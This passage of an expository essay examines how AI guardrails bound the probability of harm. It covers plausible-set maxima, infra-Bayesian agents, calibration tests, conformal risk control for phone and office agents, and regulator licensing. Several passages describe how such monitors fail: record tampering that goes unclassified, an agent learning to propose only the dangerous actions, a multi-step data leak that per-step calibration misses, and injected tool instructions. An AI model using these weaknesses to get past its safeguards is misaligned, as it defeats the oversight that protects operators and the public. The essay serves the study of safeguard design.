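Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer. If α is small enough, both hypotheses will very likely remain in the plausible set until the first recording failure. If tampering with the records also counts as harm under the hypothesis about real harm, the guardrail can refuse the first attempt to tamper. A guardrail that uses the average harm probability might permit it. If the hypothesis about real harm has a posterior of 0.005 and is the only one under which tampering counts as harm, the average for tampering is 0.005, so a guardrail with a cutoff of 0.01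 would permit it. The maximum over the plausible set is 1 for any α up to 0.005.

This works only if the guardrail classifies the action as tampering. It also doesn't help when a sensor fails by itself, because there is no action to refuse. After such a failure, the data favour the wrong hypothesis.

The predictor that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 records most reports as claims made by a particular source, and infers separately whether each claim is true. It could then weigh an engineer's note that nothing went wrong against other evidence about the pumps. But it treats direct measurements as facts, so a falsified pressure reading could still mislead it.

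### The chance that the argument is flawed

Nobody can list what a hypothesis set leaves out, but people can estimate how often careful arguments turn out to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability of the catastrophe is

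P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The first term is about 0.000000001 and the second is 0.000001. The probability of catastrophe is their sum, just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

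A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do, and not every serious error leads to a retraction. They also describe a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The accelerator had already run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the analysis. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe that. Their corrected analysis still found a very low risk, less than one in a trillion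 per year.

The formula also applies to a guardrail, with A meaning that the true hypothesis is in the plausible set. The true probability of harm is then at most the guardrail's maximum. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that the truth is missing, and that harm has a probability of 0.01 if so:

| Guardrail's maximum | Contribution if the truth is in the set | Contribution if it is missing | Total |
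|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.198 | 0.0001 | 0.198 |
| 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000099 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Accounting for the chance that the true hypothesis is missing hardly changes a high maximum, so the guardrail would still refuse at 0.2, but it multiplies the lowest maximum by about 100. The guardrail would make the same three decisions with or without this correction if its cutoff were 0.01. With a cutoff of one in a million, it could not justify permitting anything, because the corrected maximum can't be lower than the chance that the true hypothesis is missing, just as it couldn't be lower than ε in the contamination formula.

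Ord and colleagues argue that using the most extreme values or assumptions that fit the known data is not enough, because the theory, the model or the calculation may itself be wrong. This applies directly to worst-case bounds. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Even the top of their range was only about half the actual yield.

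When a risk estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, though Ord and colleagues agree that in general a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than estimated. They also consider that their own method may be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the overall probability is still about one in ten million.

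Independent arguments can reduce the doubt. The main safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three in sequence: black holes should decay; if they didn't decay, they should keep their electric charge; and if they lost their charge, the survival of dense stars shows that they would be harmless. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than any plausible chance of error in the arguments behind that figure. Guardrail designers could similarly have two teams build separate hypothesis sets, and refuse an action if the maximum probability of harm under either set is too high. If each set has an independent 1% chance of missing the true hypothesis, both miss it 0.01% of the time. But two teams that rely on the same data and textbooks will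 tend to miss the same things.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Bengio and colleagues hope that partial explanations could remove the need for a single hypothesis that is right about everything. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, starts from a similar idea. In Gelb's account, Kosoy objects that ordinary Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because all their hypotheses are simple enough for them to compute. Each infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open.

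For example, a partial hypothesis about the pumps might put the probability that a signed update causes harm between 0 and 0.01, without specifying how the software works or what attackers will do. It is true as long as the real probability stays within that range, whereas an ordinary hypothesis would also have to describe the software and the attackers correctly.

An infra-Bayesian agent can also hold several partial hypotheses and give them weights. Suppose one has a weight of 0.9 and an upper probability of harm of 0.001, and another has a weight of 0.1 and an upper probability of 0.2. If the agent trusts the weights, it takes the weighted average of the upper probabilities, 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.021. If it has no basis for the weights, it uses the worst case, 0.2.

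Infra-Bayesian updating differs from applying Bayes' rule to each member of a credal set. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent records the expected reward it would have received from them and adds it to later calculations. This keeps its choices consistent with its original plan. In Grünwald and Halpern's prediction problem, updating every distribution raised the worst-case expected loss from 1/3 to 1/2. An infra-Bayesian agent would stick to its plan of predicting 1, which would keep that loss at 1/3.

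Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study how such agents learn. An adversary first picks one partial hypothesis as the true one, without telling the learner. In each round the learner chooses an action, the adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action, and the learner sees an outcome and gets a reward. Let V be the best worst-case expected reward that a learner who knew the true hypothesis could secure per round. The regret after T rounds is

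regret = T × V − expected total reward

The learner has to match only what the true hypothesis guarantees, not the best it could have done against the adversary's actual choices. Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for one class of these problems. Its regret, or total shortfall, grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round falls about tenfold over 100 times as many rounds. They also prove that several small generalisations of this class are NP-hard, so these probably have no efficient algorithm.

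Several partial hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, note that an algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis in its set earns, on average, at least about as much as the highest reward guaranteed under any true hypothesis. Designers can therefore include a vague hypothesis that is almost certainly true alongside more specific ones, without giving up the higher rewards if a specific one is also true.

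These guarantees are about long-run reward, and a learner can cause a disaster and still have low regret. Kosoy and Pathak first describe a simpler algorithm that is "optimistic" about uncertainty. If it has no estimate of an action's possible outcomes, it tries the action to learn more. A guardrail against unprecedented harms has to block such actions.

### A bandit with a trap

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares a small infra-Bayesian agent with ordinary Bayesian ones. In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees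 an average payout of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm, but one with a different prior may pick the first. The infra-Bayesian agent stays with the second arm even if the first keeps paying more, because an adversary could lower the first arm's probability as soon as the agent switches.

Another experiment includes a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the better arm occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The reported figures imply runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better but assumes the worst case about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian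 agents give a risky world a prior probability, and those in the table always choose the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than one that knows the true world.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
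| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. With the wrong prior, a Bayesian agent that adds some randomness by sampling from its posterior does little better, with catastrophes in 64.5% of runs. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution leads to high regret, with a median of 39.6, which means choosing the poorer arm about 99 times out of 100.

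A small error in the prior can change the agent's decision. Once the agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, that arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10x, where x is the probability that the world is risky, and the other arm has 0.3. The other arm is therefore better when x is above 0.04. A Bayesian with a prior of 5% would have started out cautious, so the result again depends on distinguishing between small weights, as it did for the hidden dependency.

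This experiment does not test what happens when the truth is missing from the hypotheses, although Aryal and colleagues present infra-Bayesianism as a remedy for misspecification. Every agent's hypotheses include the risky world, with the trap and the loss it causes. The Bayesian agent that fails assigns the truth a prior of 1%, which is too low but still satisfies realizability. A harder test would leave the trap out of every agent's hypotheses. The infra-Bayesian agent would then have no reason to avoid the better arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and simple problems without changing states, and that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

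Infra-Bayesianism weakens realizability, but Kosoy and Pathak still assume that the set contains a true hypothesis, which can be partial. If the real probability that a signed update causes harm is 0.1, a hypothesis that puts it between 0 and 0.01 is as false as one that puts it at exactly 0.005. A hypothesis that allows every probability from 0 to 1 can't be false, but its upper probability of harm is 1. To get a lower figure, designers have to make some claim about what the update can do, and that claim may be wrong.

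## Testing an upper bound against outcomes

Designers can check such a claim by comparing a guardrail's upper probabilities with what happens after it permits actions. A bound is right in the long run if, among the actions given the bound u, harm occurs no more often than u:

share of harmful actions among those with bound u ≤ u, for every u

If a guardrail gives each of 1,000 independent actions an upper bound of 0.01 on its probability of causing harm, the expected number of harmful actions is at most 10. Chance could produce a few more, but 16 or more would occur less than 5% of the time if the bound were right, so a designer who saw 16 would have good reason to reject the bound. If the true rate were 0.02, this test would reject the bound about 84% of the time.

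A record with no harms is only weak evidence for a bound of one in a million, but a single harm in the first 50,000 actions would justify rejecting that bound at the 5% level.

### Passing the test by always expecting harm

A guardrail that gives every action an upper probability of 1 passes this test whatever happens. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a looser test for intervals, in which the number of events must lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A guardrail that gives every action the interval from 0 to 1 always passes that test too.

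Suppose an agent proposes 9,000 routine actions, of which 9 would cause harm, and 1,000 risky ones, of which 100 would. Four guardrails with a cutoff of 0.05 give these actions different bounds:

| Bound for routine / risky actions | Right at each bound | Right when summed | Harms permitted | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 9,891 |
| 0.02 / 0.02 | Yes | Yes | 109 | 0 |
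| 0.002 / 0.2 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 900 |
| 0.02 / 0.00001 | No | Yes | 109 | 0 |

The last guardrail badly underestimates the danger of the risky actions, but passes the looser test because it overestimates the danger of the routine ones. In the bandit experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a high overall rate of overestimation similarly hid underestimates for the most dangerous arms.

A test therefore needs a second measure that rewards tight bounds. The average bound is not a good one because it is about 0.02 for both the second and the third guardrail, although only the third separates risky actions from routine ones. The last two columns are more useful because they count both kinds of mistake at the cutoff designers will use. But designers can fill in the final column only if someone carries out the refused actions anyway. Otherwise they can use the record to find bounds that are too low,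 but not unnecessary refusals.

### Why sets are hard to score

When a forecast is a single probability, one score can measure both its accuracy and its informativeness. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes that harm has a probability of 0.2 minimizes their expected score only by reporting 0.2. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

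Someone whose credal set runs from 0.01 to 0.2 has no single expected score to minimise. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011; final version 2012) proved that no continuous single-number score can be strictly proper for intervals.

Their examples show how natural ways of scoring an interval fail. One is to score it by its more favourable end, using the upper probability if the event occurs and the lower one if it does not. The interval from 0 to 1 then gets a perfect score every time. Suppose the interval's width is added as a penalty. An interval from 0.25 to 0.75 then gets a total penalty of 9/16 whatever happens, while a flat 0.5 gets 1/4, so an unsure forecaster does better by pretending to be precise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that the philosopher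 Jim Joyce cannot hold both that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that imprecise beliefs are the right model.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove a related result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. If an honest report must do at least as well as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's set, then the score cannot depend on the report. Suppose one forecaster believes exactly 0.2 and another's set is 0 to 1. The first must do at least as well by reporting "0.2" as by reporting "0 to 1". The second's set also contains 0.2, so under 0.2 the report "0 to 1" must do at least as well as "0.2". The two reports must therefore have equal expected scores under 0.2, and the same argument applies to every other probability.

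### Scoring only the upper end

A guardrail with a cutoff uses only the upper probability, and Seidenfeld and colleagues show that a score can elicit one end of an interval by itself. For a reported upper probability y, the penalty is

(1 − y)² + 1 if harm occurs, and y² if it does not

The extra 1 does not depend on the report, but it makes the highest probability of harm the worst case. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty for reporting y is y² + 2p(1 − y), which rises with p. A forecaster who believes p lies between 0.01 and 0.2 and judges reports by their worst case therefore uses p = 0.2. Reporting 0.2 gives a worst-case expected penalty of 0.36, while reporting 0.1 or 0.3 gives 0.37. Seidenfeld and colleagues can also elicit both ends of the range by ranking reports on the score for one end and using the score for the other only to break ties. Adding the two scores would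 again favour false precision.

So designers can still ask an expert for an honest upper probability, despite the impossibility theorem. However, an honest upper probability may still be wrong, and the same score is a poor way to choose between guardrails based on their records. If harm occurs in 1% of cases, a guardrail that always reports 0.01 will have the lowest average penalty over a long record. A neural network trained to minimise this penalty would likewise learn a point estimate instead of a bound. Until the first harm occurs, a guardrail that always reports 0 will have the best score.

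Singh, Chau and Muandet recover both ends of the interval by involving the decision-maker who will use the forecast. Before the report, the decision-maker announces how it will randomly choose weights for the distributions in the reported set. After the report, it draws the weights, acts on the weighted average and pays the forecaster a share of the benefit. For example, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.2 and a weight of 0.7 on the upper end, it would act on a probability of 0.143. Any weighting might come up, so misreporting either end risks leading the decision-maker to a worse action. The method relies on different beliefs leading to different actions, so it is less useful when a guardrail can only permit or refuse. With a low cutoff, upper probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 may lead to the same refusals and earn the forecaster the same payment.

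### Good decisions and honest prices

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, also score a forecast by the losses of someone who acts on it, in their case using the worst-case rule. The data can come from several distributions, such as different groups of people, and the score is the highest average loss across them. No constant forecast can then score better than the true set of distributions, but others may tie with it.

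They treat calibration separately, by imagining that the forecaster insures the decision-maker. The premium is the highest expected loss under the forecast, and the forecast is calibrated if the insurer breaks even in the worst case. For safety, they accept a weaker condition, sub-calibration, which requires only that the premium be high enough for the insurer to at least break even in that case.

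Suppose harm costs 100, refusing costs 30, and the true harm rate varies between 0.05 and 0.2 across cities. The cutoff for refusing is 0.3, so the guardrail permits the action whether the forecast is 0.1 or 0.2, and both forecasts get the same score. But an insurer who relied on the forecast of 0.1 would charge 10 and, in the worst city, pay out 20 on average. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that even a forecast with the best possible score can undercharge in this way, whereas with single probabilities the best-scoring forecast is also calibrated.

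Updating every member of the true set gives a calibrated forecast for any loss function. A wider set is still safe in the sense of sub-calibration, but a narrower one will underestimate the loss for some loss functions. One experiment tested forecasts of whether people had jobs, treating the 50 US states as separate groups. A forecast that combined a model for each state rarely underestimated losses, while the others sometimes underestimated them by a wide margin. However, the combined forecast's worst-case losses on new data were between 5% and 21% higher than those of the best alternative, depending on how heavily each of the two kinds of error was weighted.

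### Could the truth be in the set?

Designers usually can't check directly whether a credal set contains the true distribution for each case, because each action normally happens only once and a single outcome is not enough to identify its probability. In *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) test a weaker condition, that some weighted average of the set's members is calibrated. The weights may differ from case to case, since one model may be better for old pumps and another for new ones.

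A neural network first learns the weights on separate data. The test then simulates outcomes many times from the weighted predictions and measures the calibration error each time, to see how large it would be by chance. It rejects the credal set if the error on the real outcomes is larger than, say, 95% of the simulated errors. In simulations with 400 test cases, the test wrongly rejected good sets about as often as intended and usually detected sets that excluded the truth. On photographs, the result depended heavily on which measure of calibration error the test used.

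A set of probabilities that contained the truth would include a calibrated average, so a rejection is evidence that the set doesn't contain the truth. Passing is weaker evidence that it does. Suppose half of all updates are harmless and the other half each have a 0.02 probability of harm, but the guardrail assigns every update a probability of 0.01. Its forecasts are calibrated but wrong for every update, and an agent that learned to propose only the dangerous half would double the harm rate. A very wide set also passes easily. When harms are rare, a test may not contain any. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a test on 400 cases has a 67% chance of containing no harm.

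### A guarantee without a list of hypotheses

Conformal risk control sets a guardrail's threshold directly from past outcomes, so designers do not need to list hypotheses or choose a prior. They need n calibration cases in which they know whether each possible threshold would have let harm through. A stricter threshold must never let through more harm than a looser one. For a chosen risk level α (not the plausibility level of earlier sections), they pick the most permissive threshold for which

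(number of harms let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The probability that the guardrail lets harm through in the next case is then at most α. The method also works for losses between 0 and 1 if the sum of the losses replaces the number of harms.

The guarantee assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered. The new case is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1. If designers knew its outcome, they could choose a threshold that let harm through in at most a share α of all n + 1 cases, so the probability of harm getting through in the new case would be at most α. Because they don't know the outcome, the formula adds 1 as if the new case were harmful.

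Because of that extra 1, certifying that a harm is rare takes many calibration cases. Even if no harm occurred in calibration, 1/(n + 1) has to be no larger than α, so a level of one in ten thousand requires at least 9,999 cases, or 19,999 if one harm occurred. A level of one in a million requires at least 999,999 cases with no harm.

The 3/n rule requires about 30,000 clean cases to support an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the harm rate, because it gives 95% confidence about the system being tested. Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over all the calibration records that might have occurred. A threshold with a true harm rate of 2 in 10,000 would produce 9,999 clean cases, enough for designers to approve it, about 14% of the time. The average harm rate stays below the target because designers would choose a stricter threshold the other 86% of the time.

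### Budgets for phone and office agents

Several groups have applied the method to language models. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses it to limit quantities such as the rate of safety violations without looking inside the models. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) apply it to agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. A separate model scores the risk of each proposed action, and the system carries out only actions that score below the calibrated threshold. They tested the system on tasks including 150 harmful and 150 benign ones written by people, and report that it met its risk target.

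The formula from Feng and colleagues limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out by the agent on its own. They say that a level of 0.01 keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent carries out on its own, but if it carries out only half of the proposals, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

The unit of counting matters even more when harm builds up over several steps. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. If designers divide this one harmful event by the number of steps, a long task looks safe. In three of four reported settings, a guardrail calibrated on the rate per step kept that rate within its limit but allowed harm in 13.3% or 22.5% of tasks, depending on the setting, the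 same as with no guardrail.

Yu and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks instead. They recorded 984 runs by each of two small language models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tools may return text with malicious instructions. They repeatedly split each model's runs at random into 492 for calibration and 492 for testing. Average harm per task stayed within every level they report. But with 492 calibration runs, no level below 1/493, or about 0.2%, is possible, and at strict levels the guardrail stopped almost every task.

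They also calculate what share of harmless tasks a guardrail must stop when it cannot tell them apart from harmful ones. If a share p of these indistinguishable tasks is harmful, the guardrail must stop at least 1 − α/p of the harmless ones, which is 92% when p is 13.3% and α is 1%. It can then permit more tasks without accepting more harm only if it has better information about them, such as which private data an email contains.

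The random splits make the calibration and test runs exchangeable, but deployment runs don't come from those splits, so they can differ from the calibration runs, as they can from any test. Feng and colleagues give more weight to calibration cases from the apps that people will use, but reweighting can't supply examples of an attack that no one has tried.

Conformal methods can also produce an upper probability for each action. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a score for how badly an outcome fits a case. The upper probability of harm is the share of calibration cases whose actual outcomes fit at least as badly as harm would fit the new case, with the new case included in the count. These upper probabilities define a credal set. The chance that an action gets an upper probability of t or less and then causes harm is at most t. This chance is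 averaged over all actions, so if only 1% of actions get an upper probability of 0.01 or less, all of that 1% could cause harm without violating the guarantee.

### Bounds that stay high when danger is real

A different guarantee applies specifically to cases where the danger is real. Martin's *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) reviews methods that turn data into upper probabilities for hypotheses without a prior. These methods are valid in the sense that, across repeated data sets, a true hypothesis gets an upper probability of α or less at most a fraction α of the time.

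A single posterior distribution cannot guarantee this for every hypothesis. According to the false confidence theorem (Balch et al., 2019), any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution over an unknown quantity will assign high probability to some false hypotheses arbitrarily often. For example, suppose a valve causes harm if it is within 1 mm of a certain position, and a sensor measures its position with a standard error of 100 mm. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the valve is in the dangerous zone never exceeds 0.8%, whatever the sensor reads. A guardrail with a 1% cutoff would therefore always permit the action, even when the valve is exactly at the harmful position. A less precise sensor would make the action look even safer, because it would spread the probability over a wider range.

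A valid upper probability can instead be the chance of a sensor error at least as large as the one needed to put the valve in the dangerous zone. If the reading is 100 mm from the centre of the zone, that chance is about 0.32. The guardrail would permit the action only if the reading was at least about 260 mm away, so when the valve was in the zone, it would permit the action at most 1% of the time. But it would also refuse many harmless actions until someone installed a better sensor.

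This guarantee can fail if the sensor's errors are described incorrectly. Martin also distinguishes predictions about future observations, which experience can contradict directly, from claims about quantities that nobody will ever observe. For claims about unobservable quantities, people can check only whether the method would mislead them in repeated use. A long-run harm rate is one such quantity, even though each individual harm is observable.

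### Mixing models to pass a test

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to exploit them. In 2026, Singh and colleagues proposed AI licences for providers who know more about their models than the regulator does. A provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which sets how much the provider may earn depending on the test results. The regulator wants every compliant provider, and no non-compliant one, to expect to earn more than the fee.

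Suppose the rule requires a harm rate below 1% for hospitals and for water companies separately. One model has a rate of 0% for hospitals and 1.8% for water companies, and another has the reverse, so both fail. A provider that chooses between them at random for each request has a rate of 0.9% for both kinds of customer and passes, without improving either model.

No licence can attract this provider and deter the other two, because the expected earnings from a random mixture are the average of the expected earnings from its parts. If neither model alone would earn back the fee on average, the mixture wouldn't either. The regulator therefore has to let in a non-compliant provider or keep out a compliant one, unless every mixture of non-compliant evidence distributions is also non-compliant. This is why the non-compliant distributions have to form a credal set, and Singh and colleagues prove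 that this condition is also sufficient.

A limit on the average harm rate satisfies the condition, but a limit on the highest rate among several groups usually does not, and neither does a checklist that a model fails by failing any item. The regulator can close the loophole by treating all mixtures of non-compliant models as non-compliant. In the example, the two harm rates would then have to add up to less than 1%, which would exclude an honest provider whose rates are both 0.6%.

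Singh and colleagues also show how to build licences from statistical tests in which a provider is assumed non-compliant until the evidence contradicts it. If the fee is C and a provider that passes can earn at most R, the test must pass a non-compliant provider no more than C/R of the time. In one of their experiments, the fee is 15 and the cap on earnings is 250, so the limit is 6%. But even with the burden of proof on providers, a permitted harm rate of one in a million still requires millions of clean trials.

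### Frequent harms and unprecedented ones

If a harm follows one action in a hundred, a few thousand recorded outcomes can be enough to check whether a bound is too low, and trials of refused actions can be used to check whether it is needlessly high. If the harm follows one action in ten thousand, the same checks require tens of thousands of comparable cases or more, and the agent may change before anyone has collected them. An unprecedented harm has no comparable cases, so n is 0 and the conformal formula gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1, a vacuous bound.

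Designers can still test the guardrail on milder and more common events, such as brief drops in water pressure. Poor results would be a good reason not to trust its bounds on a total loss of pressure, but good results would support those bounds only if the same mistakes affected the bounds for both kinds of event. For example, a hidden dependency that has no effect until an update removes the software would not show up in everyday readings.

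## Is a bound easier to justify than a point estimate?

When harm is too rare for anyone to test a guardrail's figures against outcomes, designers have to defend those figures by argument. The argument for preferring an upper bound has three premises and a conclusion:

1. "The probability of harm is at most u" claims less than "the probability of harm is p".
2. Adding hypotheses can only raise the maximum, so a designer who includes too many errs towards refusal.
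3. People who disagree about p can still agree on u.
4. A bound therefore needs less evidence than a point estimate.

### Claiming less

Anyone who is sure that the probability of harm is exactly 0.0021 must be at least as sure that it is no more than 0.2. In some problems this makes a bound much easier to defend. Suppose two backup pumps each fail on demand with probability 0.01, and nobody knows whether one failure makes the other more likely. The probability that both fail is at most 0.01, by a rule set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To give a single figure, engineers would need to know how the failures are connected. The probability would be 0.0001 if the failures are independent, and close to 0.01 if the same flood would disable both pumps.

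A guardrail doesn't need an exact probability, because it only compares its figure with a cutoff. Whether it permits the pump update because the average is 0.0021 or because the maximum is 0.001, designers have to defend the claim that the true probability of harm is no more than the cutoff of 0.01. The bound is easier to justify only when the guardrail refuses, because designers then need just one hypothesis that nobody has ruled out and that puts the probability of harm above the cutoff. To defend a refusal based on the average, they would have to justify weights that push the average above the cutoff.

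A bound requires more evidence than a point estimate before a guardrail can permit an action. With a uniform prior, the average harm probability falls to one in a million after about a million harmless trials. The upper bounds from the imprecise Dirichlet model and the rule of three take two to three times as many trials to fall that low.

### Adding reassuring hypotheses

When a guardrail takes the maximum over a fixed list of hypotheses, a longer list can't lower that maximum. But adding a hypothesis can lower the maximum over the plausible set that Bengio and colleagues use, because the new hypothesis takes posterior probability from the others and can push one that predicts harm out of the set.

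In the pump example, the hidden dependency has a posterior of 0.01, so a plausibility level α of 0.005 keeps it in the set. Suppose the engineers then think of two more detailed accounts of why the update is sound, and give each as much weight as the original one. When they rescale the posteriors to sum to 1, the hidden dependency's posterior falls to 0.0036, which is below α, and it drops out of the set. The maximum then falls from 0.2 to 0.001 and the guardrail permits the update, even though the engineers have learned nothing new about the pumps.

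The theorem does not support this change. The prior of the hidden dependency has shrunk along with its posterior, so designers would have to lower α in proportion to keep the same protection. But they could easily overlook this adjustment if they described the reassuring possibilities in detail and left the alarming ones as a single entry.

Even with a fixed list, erring towards refusal is cautious only if refusing is safe, and refusing was unsafe when the update closed a security hole.

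### Agreeing on a bound

Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, argues that a system should accept whatever judgements people can make, including comparisons such as "A is more probable than B", and calculate the bounds that follow. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski makes the related point that conclusions can win wide agreement when they rest on weak assumptions but often cause disputes when they rest on strong ones.

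Suppose three engineers would each give the hidden dependency a different weight, but all agree that the update is at least 90% likely to be sound and that an occasional conflict is at least twice as probable as a hidden dependency. The weight of the hidden dependency is then at most 1/30, so the average harm probability is at most about 0.0067. With a cutoff of 0.01, the guardrail can permit the update even though the engineers disagree on the weight. If they agreed only that a conflict was at least as probable as a hidden dependency, rather than at least twice as probable, the upper bound on the average would be just over 0.01 and the guardrail would refuse the update.

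This agreement bounds the average but does not help with the maximum over hypotheses, which is 0.2 for any weight that keeps the hidden dependency in the set.

Asking people directly for a bound is also problematic, according to *Elicitation*, a chapter in the textbook *Introduction to Imprecise Probabilities*, because it gives them no criterion for choosing one. One engineer may report the highest probability she thinks likely and another the highest he can imagine, so they could answer 0.01 and 0.2 while holding the same opinion.

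People who agree on a bound may still disagree about whether to act on it. An engineer whose own estimate is 0.001 can accept that the probability is at most 0.2 and still think it foolish to refuse the update because of that bound. If the group has to adopt its highest estimate, its most pessimistic member has a veto, so the others have to argue against that member's 0.2, much as they would have argued about p.

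### The most extreme hypothesis

The opposing argument has a similar structure:

1. The most extreme hypothesis in the set determines the maximum, and it is often the one that the data constrain least.
2. Deciding where the set ends is as much a judgement as choosing a point estimate, and putting bounds on that judgement starts a regress.
3. A set wide enough to be credible gives a vacuous bound, and one narrow enough to be useful rests on strong assumptions.
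4. The validation problem has therefore moved to the choice of the set without getting any smaller.

Hurricane insurance illustrates the worry about extremes. In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (2021), Roussos, Bradley and Frigg consider ten imaginary models that estimate the probability of a hurricane striking Fort Lauderdale in a given year. The two highest estimates, 0.0092 and 0.0091, come from the models with the worst scores for predictive skill, which receive only 1.6% and 1.7% of the total weight. An insurer who used the highest of the ten estimates would be relying on the least trusted model.

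The problem is worse for a guardrail because ordinary experience rules out alarming hypotheses about ordinary actions, so those that remain tend to concern situations nobody has tried. But when harm is rare, the average has almost the same weakness. The hidden dependency accounts for about 96% of the 0.0021 average, so anyone who distrusts the maximum because it comes from an untested hypothesis has nearly as much reason to distrust the average.

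### Where the set ends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any single probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, which is a reason to give a range. But a range from 0.1 to 0.8 seems arbitrary too, since nothing in the story favours it over 0.15 to 0.85. Elga mentions in a footnote that perhaps the interval itself should have vague boundaries. Making them precise would require bounds on each end of the range, then bounds on those bounds, and so on.

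Walley replies that bounds do not have to be as tight as possible. A historian can say that Aristotle lived between 400 and 300 BC without claiming that either date is exact. For the same reason, Walley rejects the objection that giving two bounds takes twice as much precision as giving a single number. This stops the regress whenever a looser bound would lead to the same decision. A guardrail that refuses the update at 0.2 would also refuse it at 0.3, so nobody has to decide which bound is right.

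The reply doesn't help when two defensible boundaries lead to different decisions. In the pump example, the maximum is 0.001 if α is 0.05 and 0.2 if α is 0.005. Designers who can't decide between these levels might choose 0.005 to be careful. But the same reasoning favours 0.0005 over 0.005, and if they keep following it, they end up including every hypothesis they can think of.

A small change in the boundary can also affect the result more than a small change in a weight. Lowering α from 0.011 to 0.009 raises the maximum from 0.001 to 0.2, while lowering the weight of the hidden dependency by the same amount only reduces the average from 0.0023 to 0.0019.

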